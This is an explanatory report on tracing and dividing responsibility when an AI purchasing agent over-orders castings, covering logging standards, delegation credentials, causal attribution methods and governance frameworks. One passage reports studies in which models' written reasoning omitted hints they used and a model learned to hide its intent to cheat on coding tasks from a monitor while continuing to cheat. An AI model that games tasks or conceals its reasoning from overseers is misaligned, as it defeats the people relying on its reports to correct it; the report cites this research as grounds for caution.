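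Supply chains already have a standard for recording what happens to physical goods, EPCIS, from GS1, the organisation behind retail barcodes. GS1's *EPCIS Standard* (2022) sets out version 2.0, which is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 19987:2024 (iTeh Standards, *Information technology*, 2024). Firms use it to share records of events, each covering what happened, when, where, why and how. An object event might record that 2,000 castings arrived at the pump maker's dock on Tuesday. A transformation event records the inputs a process consumes and the outputs it produces, such as castings that become pump housings.

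The "why" of an event is its business context, such as receiving or shipping, not the buyer's reason for placing the order. In a presentation on the standard, GS1 (2022) explains that firms exchange orders, invoices and plans through electronic data interchange, a system of structured business messages, and use EPCIS to share data on movements. The pump maker could use EPCIS data to prove that all 8,000 castings arrived and to show where the surplus went, but the data would contain nothing about the doubled demand or the limit. It would have to use the purchase order number to connect the data to the decision record.

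### Proving who gave permission

A log entry that names the purchasing manager is only as trustworthy as the log, because anyone with access could have typed the name. A digital signature is better evidence. The manager's device computes it from the text and a secret key, anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the text has changed.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, use signatures to tie an agent to a person. Their aim is that an outside party can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols that let people log in to one service through another and give apps limited access to their accounts. For the pump maker, the scheme would work as follows:

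1. The purchasing manager logs in to an identity provider, which issues an ID token, a signed digital statement of who the manager is.
2. The manager registers the agent, which has a token of its own with a unique identifier and, optionally, a description of its abilities and limitations.
3. The manager signs a delegation token. This refers to the other two tokens, sets out what the agent may do, and gives an expiry date or a way to revoke the permission.
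4. The castings supplier checks the tokens before it accepts an order. The delegation token can include an address for logs, so that the supplier can report what the agent did.

South and colleagues consider plain language too unreliable for setting an agent's limits. "The agent may spend up to €50,000 on castings" could refer to an order, a day or a month, and a language model might interpret it in any of these ways. They suggest having a model translate the sentence into a structured rule, which the person then corrects and approves. That step could have prevented the loss here, because a well-designed rule would have a field for what the limit applies to, and the manager would have seen "each order" there. South and colleagues leave open how reliably models make such translations. They also warn that people who receive too many permission requests start to approve them without looking.

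When agents pass work to other agents, the chain of permissions gets longer. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposed extension, would require systems to validate the whole chain and check that nobody passes on more authority than they have. It also recommends a time limit on each delegation. These rules would not have stopped the castings order, because each of the four orders was within the agent's permission. A valid credential proves that the manager granted a permission, even if it was a bad one.

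### Where the official standards stand

Two standards that were still unfinished in mid-2026 bear on the EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that the international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, had just reached its final draft. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment.

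VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. In that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight all trigger log entries. Entries should include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs, and should be linked to design decisions, data flows and governance controls. The draft is most detailed on errors, covering codes, severity, retries and recovery steps.

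That emphasis suits a crash better than the castings order, in which no program reported an error. The feed delivered a file, the agent bought the quantity in it, and the limit check passed. A log that concentrates on errors might contain nothing unusual for that morning. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), from Germany's national standards body, DIN, the same draft's contents list includes one promising trigger, inputs with outlying values. If the pump maker normally needs about 4,000 castings, a demand for 8,000 might have set it off.

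The draft does not require a fixed format, so each company still has to decide what its record looks like. A company could comply in some respects with a log that omits the field the castings investigation depends on.

Work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for a possible project. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose to link agents to specific users, log what the agents do, and track the provenance of prompts and input data. Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to make logs tamper-proof, how to bind an agent's action to a human authorisation, and how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can later deny having authorised or taken an action.

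The proposed project would start with agents inside one organisation and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. Its suggested uses are office work, security and software development. A manufacturer could apply much of the office work example, but the paper does not cover agents that send orders to another firm.

The same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes research on agent identity, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk, reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, one of the concept paper's four contributors, was due to discuss the feedback and NIST's next steps on 10 November. Manufacturers that deploy agents can now build on established protocols, but they have no finished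 official guide to combining them.

### Where the trail breaks

Letting many programs log in to the purchasing system through a shared service account is one of several common practices that can stop a trace before it reaches a person. Every order then appears to have the same author, whether it came from the agent, a nightly program or a technician who knew the password. The remedy is to give each agent a separate identity, preferably with its own cryptographic key, since *OpenID Connect for Agents* advises against shared secrets. Somebody then has to issue, renew and revoke these keys, and older purchasing software may need changes before it can accept them.

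A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged product name without notice, and Cobbe and colleagues found that service agreements often allow this. The pump maker could then rerun the purchase with the same data and get a different result without knowing why. The company can ask for a fixed version, record that version in each run and test a new one on past orders before switching. This takes staff time and delays improvements, and it works only until the provider retires the old version. Even a fixed version may produce different outputs for the same request, so the company also needs to store each output.

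Overwritten data could do the most damage in the castings case. Suppose somebody notices the double count and corrects the feed the next morning. An investigator who opens the feed a week later would find demand for 4,000 castings beside orders for 8,000, and conclude that the AI model caused the difference. The correction was sensible, but it erased the evidence of the double count.

The simplest remedy is to save a copy of what the agent read. If each run reads 5 megabytes and the agent makes 500 runs a day, the copies come to about 0.9 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, takes up almost no space, but it can prove only that the file has changed and can't restore the old contents.

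Hashes are more useful for protecting the log itself. Each new entry $r_i$ gets a fingerprint that also covers the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

Anyone who alters an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If another firm holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, the alteration will show. The method does not detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

Corrections can follow EPCIS practice. Since 2016 the standard has let a firm declare an earlier event wrong and point to the events that correct it, so the history contains both the mistake and the correction. Keeping everything is expensive mainly because the firm must control access to customer and personal data and decide when to delete them. VDE notes that under the draft logging standard, firms would keep long term only the logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes. A manufacturer that deletes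 the rest after three months may no longer have the records it needs if the surplus castings are discovered in the fourth.

Other firms will hold some of the evidence. The software provider may store the tool calls, the model provider the requests to its model, and the supplier the messages it received. Contracts can give the pump maker access to these records, but waiting until a dispute starts is risky, because by then the other firm may have deleted them or have a reason not to cooperate. Receiving a copy of each run as it happens is safer. This requires an agreed format, a connection between the firms' systems and somebody to notice when the copies stop arriving. The draft logging standard allows third parties access only if they have permission and can keep the logs secure and confidential, so the pump maker would also have to pay for adequate protection.

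Finally, a firm may refuse to share a record because it contains trade secrets, such as a provider's prompt or a supplier's pricing. The provider could give the pump maker a hash of the prompt on the day of the order and show the text to an independent examiner if a dispute arises. The examiner can then check the text against the hash to confirm that it is the original. South and colleagues describe another option, credentials that let the holder disclose only the claims a particular check requires. With either option, the pump maker cannot read all the evidence itself, and the examiner will charge a fee.

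The provider's secrecy about its model would matter little in the castings order. The demand data belong to the pump maker, which is also entitled to know what limit its integrator set. The investigator can find the people responsible for the data and the limit without learning how the provider built its model.

### The agent's own explanation

Even a complete record of the castings order does not show why the agent split the purchase into four. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may omit something that influenced the decision. Suppose the agent had written that smaller orders would suit the supplier's delivery schedule. This might be true, or the limit might have influenced the split without appearing in the text.

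Experiments give good reason to be cautious about a model's written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint placed in a test question, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that when training penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on coding tasks, the model could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating.

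The pump maker should still keep the agent's reasoning, since it may contain a useful lead, such as a reference to a demand of 8,000. But to find out whether the limit caused the split, it should run a copy of the agent many times on the saved data, disconnected from the supplier, first with the €50,000 limit and then with a €200,000 limit. If the agent usually splits the purchase under the lower limit and usually places a single order under the higher one, the limit probably influenced its decision. If it splits the purchase just as often under both, something else caused the split.

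## How can the fault be located and divided, and how reliable are the methods?

With a complete decision record, an investigator at the pump maker can find the double count, the per-order limit and the unread summary. The company still has to work out how much each of these three failures contributed to the €60,000 loss. It may want to recover part of the money from its integrator, and it has to decide which failure to fix first. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to divide an outcome among its causes. For longer runs, where the fault is hard to spot, researchers have also built software that reads the log and identifies the faulty step.

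### Would the loss have happened anyway?

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which a failure is a cause of a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. To apply the test, the investigator imagines the same events without the failure and asks whether the company would still have lost the money.

When the failure is an omission, whether it made a difference depends on what the investigator assumes would have happened instead. If the integrator had set no limit, the agent would still have bought 8,000 castings, so the integrator's work seems to have made no difference. If the integrator had applied the limit to the total, the purchase would have gone to a person who might have stopped it. The comparison with a proper limit is obviously the relevant one, but choosing it requires a judgment about what the integrator should have done, and the log doesn't contain that judgment.

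That person might also have approved the purchase, so the investigator can only estimate how likely each change was to prevent the loss. Suppose a correct feed would certainly have prevented it, a limit on the total would have done so with a probability of 0.7, and a proper review by the planner with a probability of 0.5. Suppose too that the limit and the review work independently, so the planner is just as likely to notice the error when the approver misses it. Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions, since both people would be looking at the same plausible quantity. The company could test the 0.5 estimate for the planner by planting errors in old summaries and counting how many a planner catches.

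In a civil case, an English or American court normally asks whether the loss would more likely than not have been avoided without a given fault. The feed and the limit pass that test. The planner's failure, at exactly 0.5, does not, but it would at 0.51, so a tiny change in a rough estimate decides whether it counts as a cause. The test also does not help divide the loss between the feed and the limit, because both pass.

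The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm, like the missing valve and the missing seal on the production line. If only one part had been missing, the line would still have stopped, so neither shortage is a but-for cause. The NESS condition counts both as causes, but it doesn't measure how much each contributed.

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that does. They define a party's degree of responsibility as

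$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's own act became decisive. For the missing valve, $k$ is 1: if the seal had arrived, the valve alone would have stopped the line. Each supplier therefore scores 1/2. One of Chockler and Halpern's own examples is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6. If the winner gets six votes to five, each supporter scores 1.

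If each of the three safeguards in the castings order would certainly have worked, then each failure was decisive, $k$ is 0 for all of them, and all three parties score 1. A score of 1 means that the party could have prevented the loss without anyone else doing anything differently. Because the scores add up to 3, they cannot be used as shares of a bill. They can still help a company decide what to repair, since fixing any one of the three safeguards would have been enough.

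Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what that person believed. If the employee who maintains the feed was 90% sure that the purchasing software removed duplicates, the employee's expected responsibility is only 0.1. A careless belief can therefore reduce a person's blame, unless the investigator uses what the person should have believed instead.

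### Cause and foresight in one formula

Hu and colleagues, whose case for keeping provenance includes evidence of what each party knew, combine cause and foresight in a single rule. They define the causal contribution of a party $p$ as the probability of the harm as things went, minus its probability with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised:

$$\kappa(p) = \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{what happened}) - \Pr(\text{harm} \mid p\text{'s decisions neutralised})$$

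This comparison keeps the party in its role but corrects its conduct, so the integrator still sets a limit, but a sound one. The first probability is 1 because the pump maker did suffer the loss. The second is 0 with a correct feed, 0.3 with a limit on the total and 0.5 with a proper review. Subtracting the second from the first gives contributions of 1, 0.7 and 0.5.

Each party that could reasonably have foreseen the harm bears responsibility in proportion to its contribution, and any other party bears none. The test is what a reasonably informed person in that role should have anticipated, so a party cannot reduce its share by staying ignorant. Any remaining responsibility goes to what Hu and colleagues call the institutional layer, the bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation but failed to.

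If all three parties could have foreseen the loss and nothing is left over, the contributions add up to 2.2, and the rule divides the €60,000 as follows:

- Feed: 1/2.2 of the loss, about €27,300
- Limit: 0.7/2.2, about €19,100
- Planner: 0.5/2.2, about €13,600

This rule treats foresight as all or nothing. If the integrator could not reasonably have foreseen that several orders might add up, its €19,100 shifts to the others, raising the feed's share to €40,000 and the planner's to €20,000. A party that should have had a vague suspicion must still be classed as either able or unable to foresee the problem.

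The size of the institutional remainder is a bigger problem. The rule requires that shares be proportional to contributions, that everyone who foreseeably contributed gets more than zero, and that the shares and the remainder add up to 1. Many divisions meet these conditions, because they fix the ratio between the parties' shares but not the total. The remainder could be zero or half. If it were half, the shares for the feed, the limit and the planner would be about €13,600, €9,500 and €6,800. A company could exploit this by attributing most of a loss to the lack of an industry standard.

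The rule also has the same weakness as the but-for test. If the valve and the seal are both missing, removing either supplier's failure alone leaves the probability of a stoppage at 1. Both suppliers' contributions are therefore zero, and the rule assigns all the responsibility to institutions.

Hu and colleagues call causal contribution a theoretical anchor that isn't directly observed, and suggest approximating it from logs, replays and controlled experiments. As a first step, they built monitors that follow an agent's run as it happens and estimate its risk of failing within the next few steps. On four existing test sets, including web navigation and customer service, the monitors predicted failure far better than chance and better than a language model with no special training. One version sorts behaviour into human-readable states. In web navigation, an early return to the homepage carried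 a failure risk of 0.86, and a badly aimed search query a risk of 0.51.

They take these results as evidence that causal contribution can be estimated during a run. The evidence is weak because the experiments test how well the monitors predict failure, not how well they measure each party's contribution. A monitor might learn that runs with unusually large orders often end badly, and flag the castings order in time for somebody to stop it, but its warning would not show whether the feed or the limit was at fault. To estimate a contribution, someone has to change one party's decision, run the agent again and count how often the harm still occurs.

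### Dividing the €60,000 another way

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort, handles overlapping causes better. In the castings order, each party joins a group by doing its job properly and gets credit for how much it raises the group's chance of preventing the loss. That amount depends on who has already joined, so the method averages it over every sequence in which the parties could join.

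| Order of joining | Feed adds | Limit adds | Planner adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed, limit, planner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed, planner, limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit, feed, planner | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Limit, planner, feed | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Planner, feed, limit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Planner, limit, feed | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.1 | 1.75 | 1.15 |

In the fourth row, the limit alone prevents the loss with a probability of 0.7. The planner then halves the remaining 0.3 probability of loss, and a correct feed removes the last 0.15. Each of the six orders accounts for a sixth of the bill, or €10,000, so the feed's share is €31,000, the limit's €17,500 and the planner's €11,500.

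The results so far, along with two variations, compare like this:

| Method and assumption | Feed | Limit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of Hu and colleagues, no remainder | €27,300 | €19,100 | €13,600 |
| Shapley values | €31,000 | €17,500 | €11,500 |
| Shapley values, planner unable to review 300 lines | €39,000 | €21,000 | €0 |
| Either method, if every safeguard would certainly have worked | €20,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |

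The first two rows differ because the methods treat overlap differently. Hu and colleagues' rule tests each failure with the other two still in place. If the approver would have stopped the purchase, a correct feed would have stopped it too, so the rule counts some of the same prevention twice and then scales all the shares down by the same factor. Shapley values account for the overlap before dividing. The feed's share is about €3,700 higher under this method because correcting the feed still adds some prevention after the other two failures are corrected, while correcting those two adds none once the feed is correct.

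The third row matters more in practice. If nobody could realistically have reviewed 300 lines, the planner drops out of the calculation and the other two must cover €11,500, about three times the effect of switching formulas. Finding out what the planner could have done therefore deserves more of an investigator's time than choosing a formula.

In the last row, both methods assign each party a third of the loss, while Chockler and Halpern give each a 1. These results are consistent. Any one of the three could have prevented the whole loss, so causation gives no reason for one to pay more than the others.

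Shapley values also divide the cost sensibly in the case of the missing valve and seal. Supplying one part achieves nothing until the other has arrived, and each supplier comes second in half of the possible orderings, so each bears half of the cost.

But the shares depend on whom the investigator counts as a separate party. Suppose the purchasing manager could also have insisted on a limit on the total, so that either the manager or the integrator could have corrected the limit. With four parties instead of three, the manager and the integrator owe €12,250 each. The limit now accounts for €24,500 of the loss instead of €17,500, and the feed's share falls from €31,000 to €25,750, although nothing about the feed or the limit has changed. A party in a dispute could therefore reduce what it owes by getting more people counted as separate parties.

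Shapley values seem the better choice for dividing money, provided that the investigator first removes anyone who could not have foreseen or prevented the loss. They always add up to the whole amount, and they work both when causes overlap and when each cause would have been enough on its own. But a figure such as €17,500 looks much more precise than the guesses it is based on. If the planner's chance of noticing the error was 0.2 instead of 0.5, the planner's share falls from €11,500 to €4,600.

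### Software that looks for the faulty step

So far, the investigator has known where to look. In a long run, finding the faulty step may be the hardest part. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes runs of 50 to 200 steps, in which a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50. A conventional program often stops with an error message near the fault, whereas an agent can continue and produce a plausible but wrong result.

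Failure attribution means finding which step or component in a chain of actions caused a bad result. Automated methods usually ask a language model to read the log and name the agent at fault and the step where things went wrong. Researchers commonly test these methods on Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People have marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, which amounts to a but-for test on the log.

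*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the collection. A team of agents has to count the films that appear in both of two top-ten lists. One agent retrieves a table that contains everything needed. At step 16 another agent compares the lists and overlooks the film *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team reports five shared films instead of six. The decisive error is the oversight at step 16, not the wrong answer at step 19, and the agent that retrieved the table did nothing wrong.

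In October, Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested newer models on Who&When for *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). On the harder, hand-crafted runs, which average 29 steps, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of cases but the right step in only 36%. On shorter runs, which average 9 steps, it identified the agent in 67% and the step in 51%. The older Claude Opus 4.8 identified the step in 39% of the long runs, slightly more than Opus 5. The difference is probably not real, because the percentages fit a test set of just 28 long runs, in which one case changes the result by more than three points.

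A model can easily identify the right agent but the wrong step, because a run has few agents and each acts many times. In tests by Duan and colleagues on another collection, picking a step at random identified the right agent 41% of the time. An investigator at the pump maker would gain little from learning only that the purchasing agent was at fault. They would also need to know whether the fault lay in the data it read, its plan or the orders it sent.

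Zheng and colleagues think that models' internal activity contains more information about the failing step than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to find the failing step from the internal activity of small open models. For one of these models, Qwen 7B, the best prompting method found the right step in 14% of the short runs, and the probe found it in 48%. Connecting the parts of the model that seem to locate the error with the parts that write the answer raised the accuracy of the model's answers to 30%. This is promising for researchers, but a manufacturer that rents a model over the internet normally has no access to its internal activity, and would also need a stock of failures with known causes to train the probe.

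Better methods of analysing the log have helped more. *DeFA* first works out which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and finally asks a model to choose the decisive step. Across all 184 Who&When runs, this method found the right agent in 72% and the exact step in 53%. The same model found the exact step in only 18% when it read the whole log at once. Its answer was still within three steps of the right one 69% of the time, against 72% for the full method, so the simple approach is nearly as good for someone who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

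In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) start from the user's complaint and work back. Their software proposes repairs to earlier steps and uses a model to assess which one would have prevented the failure, without running the agent again. In November they reported relative gains over the best earlier methods of 37% on the automatically generated part of Who&When and 14% on the hand-crafted part. In tests on a wireless-network agent whose runs had several root causes, the software found a third more of the causes than the best earlier method. Those tests are closer to the pump maker's situation, where a tool that looks for a single cause would miss two of the three failures.

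### Planted errors and real ones

Labelling failures by hand is slow, so researchers also create them deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, which has produced 12,326 failed runs in which the location of the fault is known. Scores on these are much higher than on hand-labelled failures. The method in *DeFA* found the exact step in 80% of a sample of 300, and Duan and colleagues' method found it in 91% of 6,257.

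The method of Duan and colleagues found the exact step in only 27% of naturally occurring failures in one collection and 37% in another. A planted error probably stands out from the sound steps around it, while a natural one may grow out of several small misjudgements. A buyer who sees 91% accuracy advertised in a sales brochure should ask whether the seller tested planted or natural errors.

The method is more useful for narrowing the search. In the collection where it picked the right step 37% of the time, its three best guesses included that step in 78% of cases. However, Duan and colleagues trained it on labelled failures, and it depends on new failures being similar to those. When they tested it on agent software that was not in its training data, it found the planted error in 49% of all runs, as often as if it had always blamed the last step. A manufacturer's purchasing agent is quite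 likely to be missing from any such tool's training data.

Good records also help locate the fault. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with full records of what each agent received and produced. With only the outputs and no description of the system, their standard method found the right step in 17% of cases. The full record raised this to 30%, and rerunning the agent from suspicious points raised it to 33%. They also re-examined Who&When, which has only the agents' outputs, and concluded that in at least 21% of its cases nobody could reliably identify the fault from those alone. The pump maker could face the same difficulty if it had kept the four purchase orders but not the demand data behind them.

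None of this work was designed to test supply-chain decisions. Who&When and the runs that Chen and colleagues collected come mainly from programming and general assistant tasks, such as answering questions using the web. Those tasks have right answers that a tester can check, whereas the right quantity of castings to buy depends on a forecast, and a purchase that looks excessive in March may turn out to be lucky in June. Accuracy in a factory could be lower than in the tests, or higher where the log is short and the data are well organised. The methods would have to be tested on real purchasing failures to find out.

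### When experts disagree about the fault

Some of the low scores may reflect a problem with the tests. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that each failure has one correct answer. They gave 289 logs to three experienced AI engineers, who each marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Pairs of engineers disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, 16% were marked by all three and 56% by only one. In one example, the agents started by writing code, which one engineer considered reasonable and another considered a mistake because they expected a web search first.

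In and colleagues used these votes to build a test called MP-Bench, which ranks the steps by how many engineers marked them and compares a model's ranking with theirs. They ran each model three times and counted how often it chose each step. A score of 1 would be perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs, where random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter runs, where random ranking scored 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that models can do this work well and that earlier tests made the models look worse than they are by accepting only a single answer.

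They are right that a test should not mark a reasonable answer wrong, but their conclusion goes too far. A score of 0.44 is still far from agreement with the engineers. The engineers were also deliberately given no guidance on what should count as a fault, so some of their disagreements may not be differences of perspective. When Chen and colleagues had experts label failures under one definition, the experts agreed reasonably well even before they discussed the hard cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different logs, but it suggests that a company can avoid some arguments by defining a fault in writing before anything goes wrong.

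In the same study, attributing a failure by hand took each of the three engineers about 31 minutes for a long run and 14 for a short one. For a €60,000 loss, the pump maker can easily justify having three people read the log independently and compare their answers. Automated attribution makes more sense for the hundreds of small failures that nobody would otherwise look at. For these, In and colleagues recommend combining models from different developers, which matched the engineers' answers better than repeated answers from a single model did.

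### From a step to a person

Even a perfect tool would need a rule for choosing among several failures, and that rule can determine who gets the blame. Under the Who&When definition, the castings run went wrong when the doubled figure entered it, because that is the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the loss. If a later participant has the explicit job of catching an error, Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the point where that participant misses it, since the run could still have recovered until then. Under their rule, the failure in the pump maker's log would lie with the limit check, not the feed. It would lie with the planner if the company had explicitly told the planner to catch bad orders and could still have cancelled them when the summary arrived.

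Neither rule traces the fault to the integrator. The limit check worked as set, but a person had entered the wrong setting before the run began, and software that chooses among the steps of a run cannot pick an earlier event. The planner's failure was to do nothing, so it does not appear in the agent's log either.

Listing who maintains each component does not make those people responsible for its faults. In Hu and colleagues' example, their monitor flags a badly aimed search query, and they attribute it to the developer of the search skill for failing to specify what the skill should retrieve. The monitor had detected only that such queries tend to precede failure. Hu and colleagues themselves judged, probably fairly, that the developer should have been more specific.

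The pump maker needs the same kind of judgement about what each person should have done, given that person's job, knowledge and means. If the employee who maintains the demand feed knew that an agent used it to buy parts, and was supposed to check it for duplicates, that employee is at fault. But suppose the employee built the feed years ago for a monthly sales report, in which duplicates did no harm, and somebody later connected the purchasing agent to it without telling anyone. Then the fault lies mainly with whoever connected it. The log and the probability that a correct feed would have prevented the loss are the same in both cases.

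## How much may an agent decide alone, and who owns its decisions?

People would have less to argue about if somebody had told the employee who maintains the demand feed that an agent would use it to buy parts. To settle such matters before it switches an agent on, a company has to write down what the agent may decide alone, who answers for each kind of decision, whom the agent must ask when it reaches a limit, and who can stop it.

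Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, has issued official guidance on this, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The January edition advises companies to assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, build in technical controls, and inform and train the people who use agents. The revised May edition draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and includes case studies. The framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

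IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions it may take, from its autonomy, the freedom to decide how to reach its goal. A company can restrict either. The pump maker restricted the agent's actions with its €50,000 limit but left it free to decide how to divide a purchase. A fixed procedure of one order per demand update would have produced a single €160,000 order, which would have gone to a person even with the limit badly applied.

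### A register with names in it

An agent register is a list of every agent a company runs. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and tracking all identities and permissions in one central system, so that the company can notice odd behaviour and remove agents it no longer needs. For the castings agent, a useful entry would contain the exact wording of the spending limit, every data source the agent reads, and the name of each source's maintainer. Whoever listed the demand feed would have had to find its maintainer, and would probably have mentioned the agent to them.

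IMDA's framework would tie each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Only a human user is enough for tracing responsibility, because a department cannot explain a decision until someone in it takes on that job, and a supervising agent needs an owner of its own. A manufacturer that follows the framework should therefore name a person even where IMDA would accept a department.

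Naming an owner for each class of decision makes more sense than naming one for each agent, because one agent may both reorder castings and reschedule machines, which are different people's work, and several agents may buy the same part. IMDA describes a similar arrangement at the accounting firm PwC in Singapore, for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for responsible use and adequate human oversight, while a risk team advises on controls, developers build and monitor the system, and specialists check each draft. But in purchasing, often nobody checks each order, so the owner depends much more on the limits set on what the agent may decide alone.

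IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent wider permissions than their own. A buyer who may commit €30,000, for example, could not authorise an agent to commit €50,000. Gieger and Metzger also want the rules for authorising agents to be at least as strict as those for authorising people.

### Sorting decisions by risk

Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests into tiers before it let an agent handle them. According to IMDA's case study, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a sample is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which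 include security changes.

A manufacturer can ask the same questions, but few of its purchases are as easy to undo as a password reset. The pump maker recovered only a quarter of what it paid for its surplus castings. A surplus of standard bearings would have done less harm, since the factory would eventually have used them. "Routine reorder" is therefore too broad a class for a single limit, and parts that only one company can use should have a lower one.

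The table shows how the pump maker might divide four classes of decision. The limits are invented.

| Decision | What the agent may do alone | Owner | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reorder of castings | Buy from approved suppliers, up to €90,000 in any 30 days across all orders and agents | Purchasing manager | Purchasing manager, then a named deputy after four hours |
| New supplier | Request and compare quotes, but place no order | Supplier quality manager | Supplier quality manager; the finance director too if the supplier wants payment in advance |
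| Schedule change | Move jobs between machines within the next 48 hours if no customer's delivery date changes | Production manager | Shift supervisor; production manager if a delivery date would slip |
| Safety-relevant change, such as a different alloy for a pump housing | Report the need and prepare the documents | Chief engineer | Chief engineer; the affected work waits for an answer |

Only the first row sets its limit in money. A spending limit would be nearly useless for the last row, because a cheaper alloy would stay within the limit and could still crack under pressure.

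Some manufacturers also review agents with more agency more closely before anyone may use them. The drug maker MSD, another of IMDA's cases, distinguishes five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, while those at the higher levels need a review of how they fit into the company's systems, with testing where appropriate. MSD also confines agents that come with purchased software to that software by default. Under such a rule, an agent inside a planning program could not create orders in a separate purchasing system until somebody approved the connection.

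### How small orders get past a limit

People split purchases to stay below approval limits long before software could. A limit on single orders makes it easy to split purchases, deliberately or not, because it doesn't cap the number of orders. The pump maker's agent could have placed forty orders of €40,000 without asking anyone.

A cumulative limit adds each new order to the earlier ones. If $v$ is the value of the new order, $W$ is the set of orders for the same part in the previous 30 days, and $C$ is the ceiling, the software lets the order through only if

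$$v + \sum_{j \in W} v_j \le C$$

Suppose the pump maker had set $C$ at €90,000 and had placed no other recent orders for castings. The first order brings the total to €40,000 and the second to €80,000, so the software sends both. The third would bring it to €120,000, so the software holds it and refers it to the purchasing manager. By then the company has ordered the 4,000 castings it needs.

If it had applied the old €50,000 ceiling to the total, the second order would have gone to a person, but so would nearly every correct purchase, since 4,000 castings cost €80,000. The purchasing manager would soon approve these requests out of habit. The ceiling should be a little above normal spending, and somebody has to revise it when prices or sales change.

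The software could also add up the whole run before it sends anything. The manager would then get one request for €160,000 instead of a request for another €40,000, so the size of the purchase would be obvious.

A cumulative limit can fail too:

- If it resets on the first of each month, the agent can spend €80,000 on 31 March and €80,000 on 1 April. A rolling period of 30 days prevents this.
- If it counts each agent or supplier separately, two agents can each spend up to the ceiling on the same part.
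- If the software adds an order to the total only after the supplier confirms it, four orders sent within a second can all pass, because each check finds a total of zero. The software has to reserve the money before it sends the order.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses a limit of this kind for its payroll agent, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that caps the combined bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Payroll suits this method because the company knows almost exactly what the total should be. Demand for castings varies more, so the margin has to be wider, and a small order counted twice could fit inside it.

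Spending limits also don't stop an agent from buying too little, as in Foley's example of the agent that cuts reserve stock too far. Preventing this requires a minimum stock level that the agent is not allowed to change.

A check on quantities can help with both mistakes, but only if its figures come from a separate source. If the pump maker had capped purchases at the demand shown in the feed, the error would have doubled the cap too. A comparison with the number of castings the factory used last year would have exposed the error.

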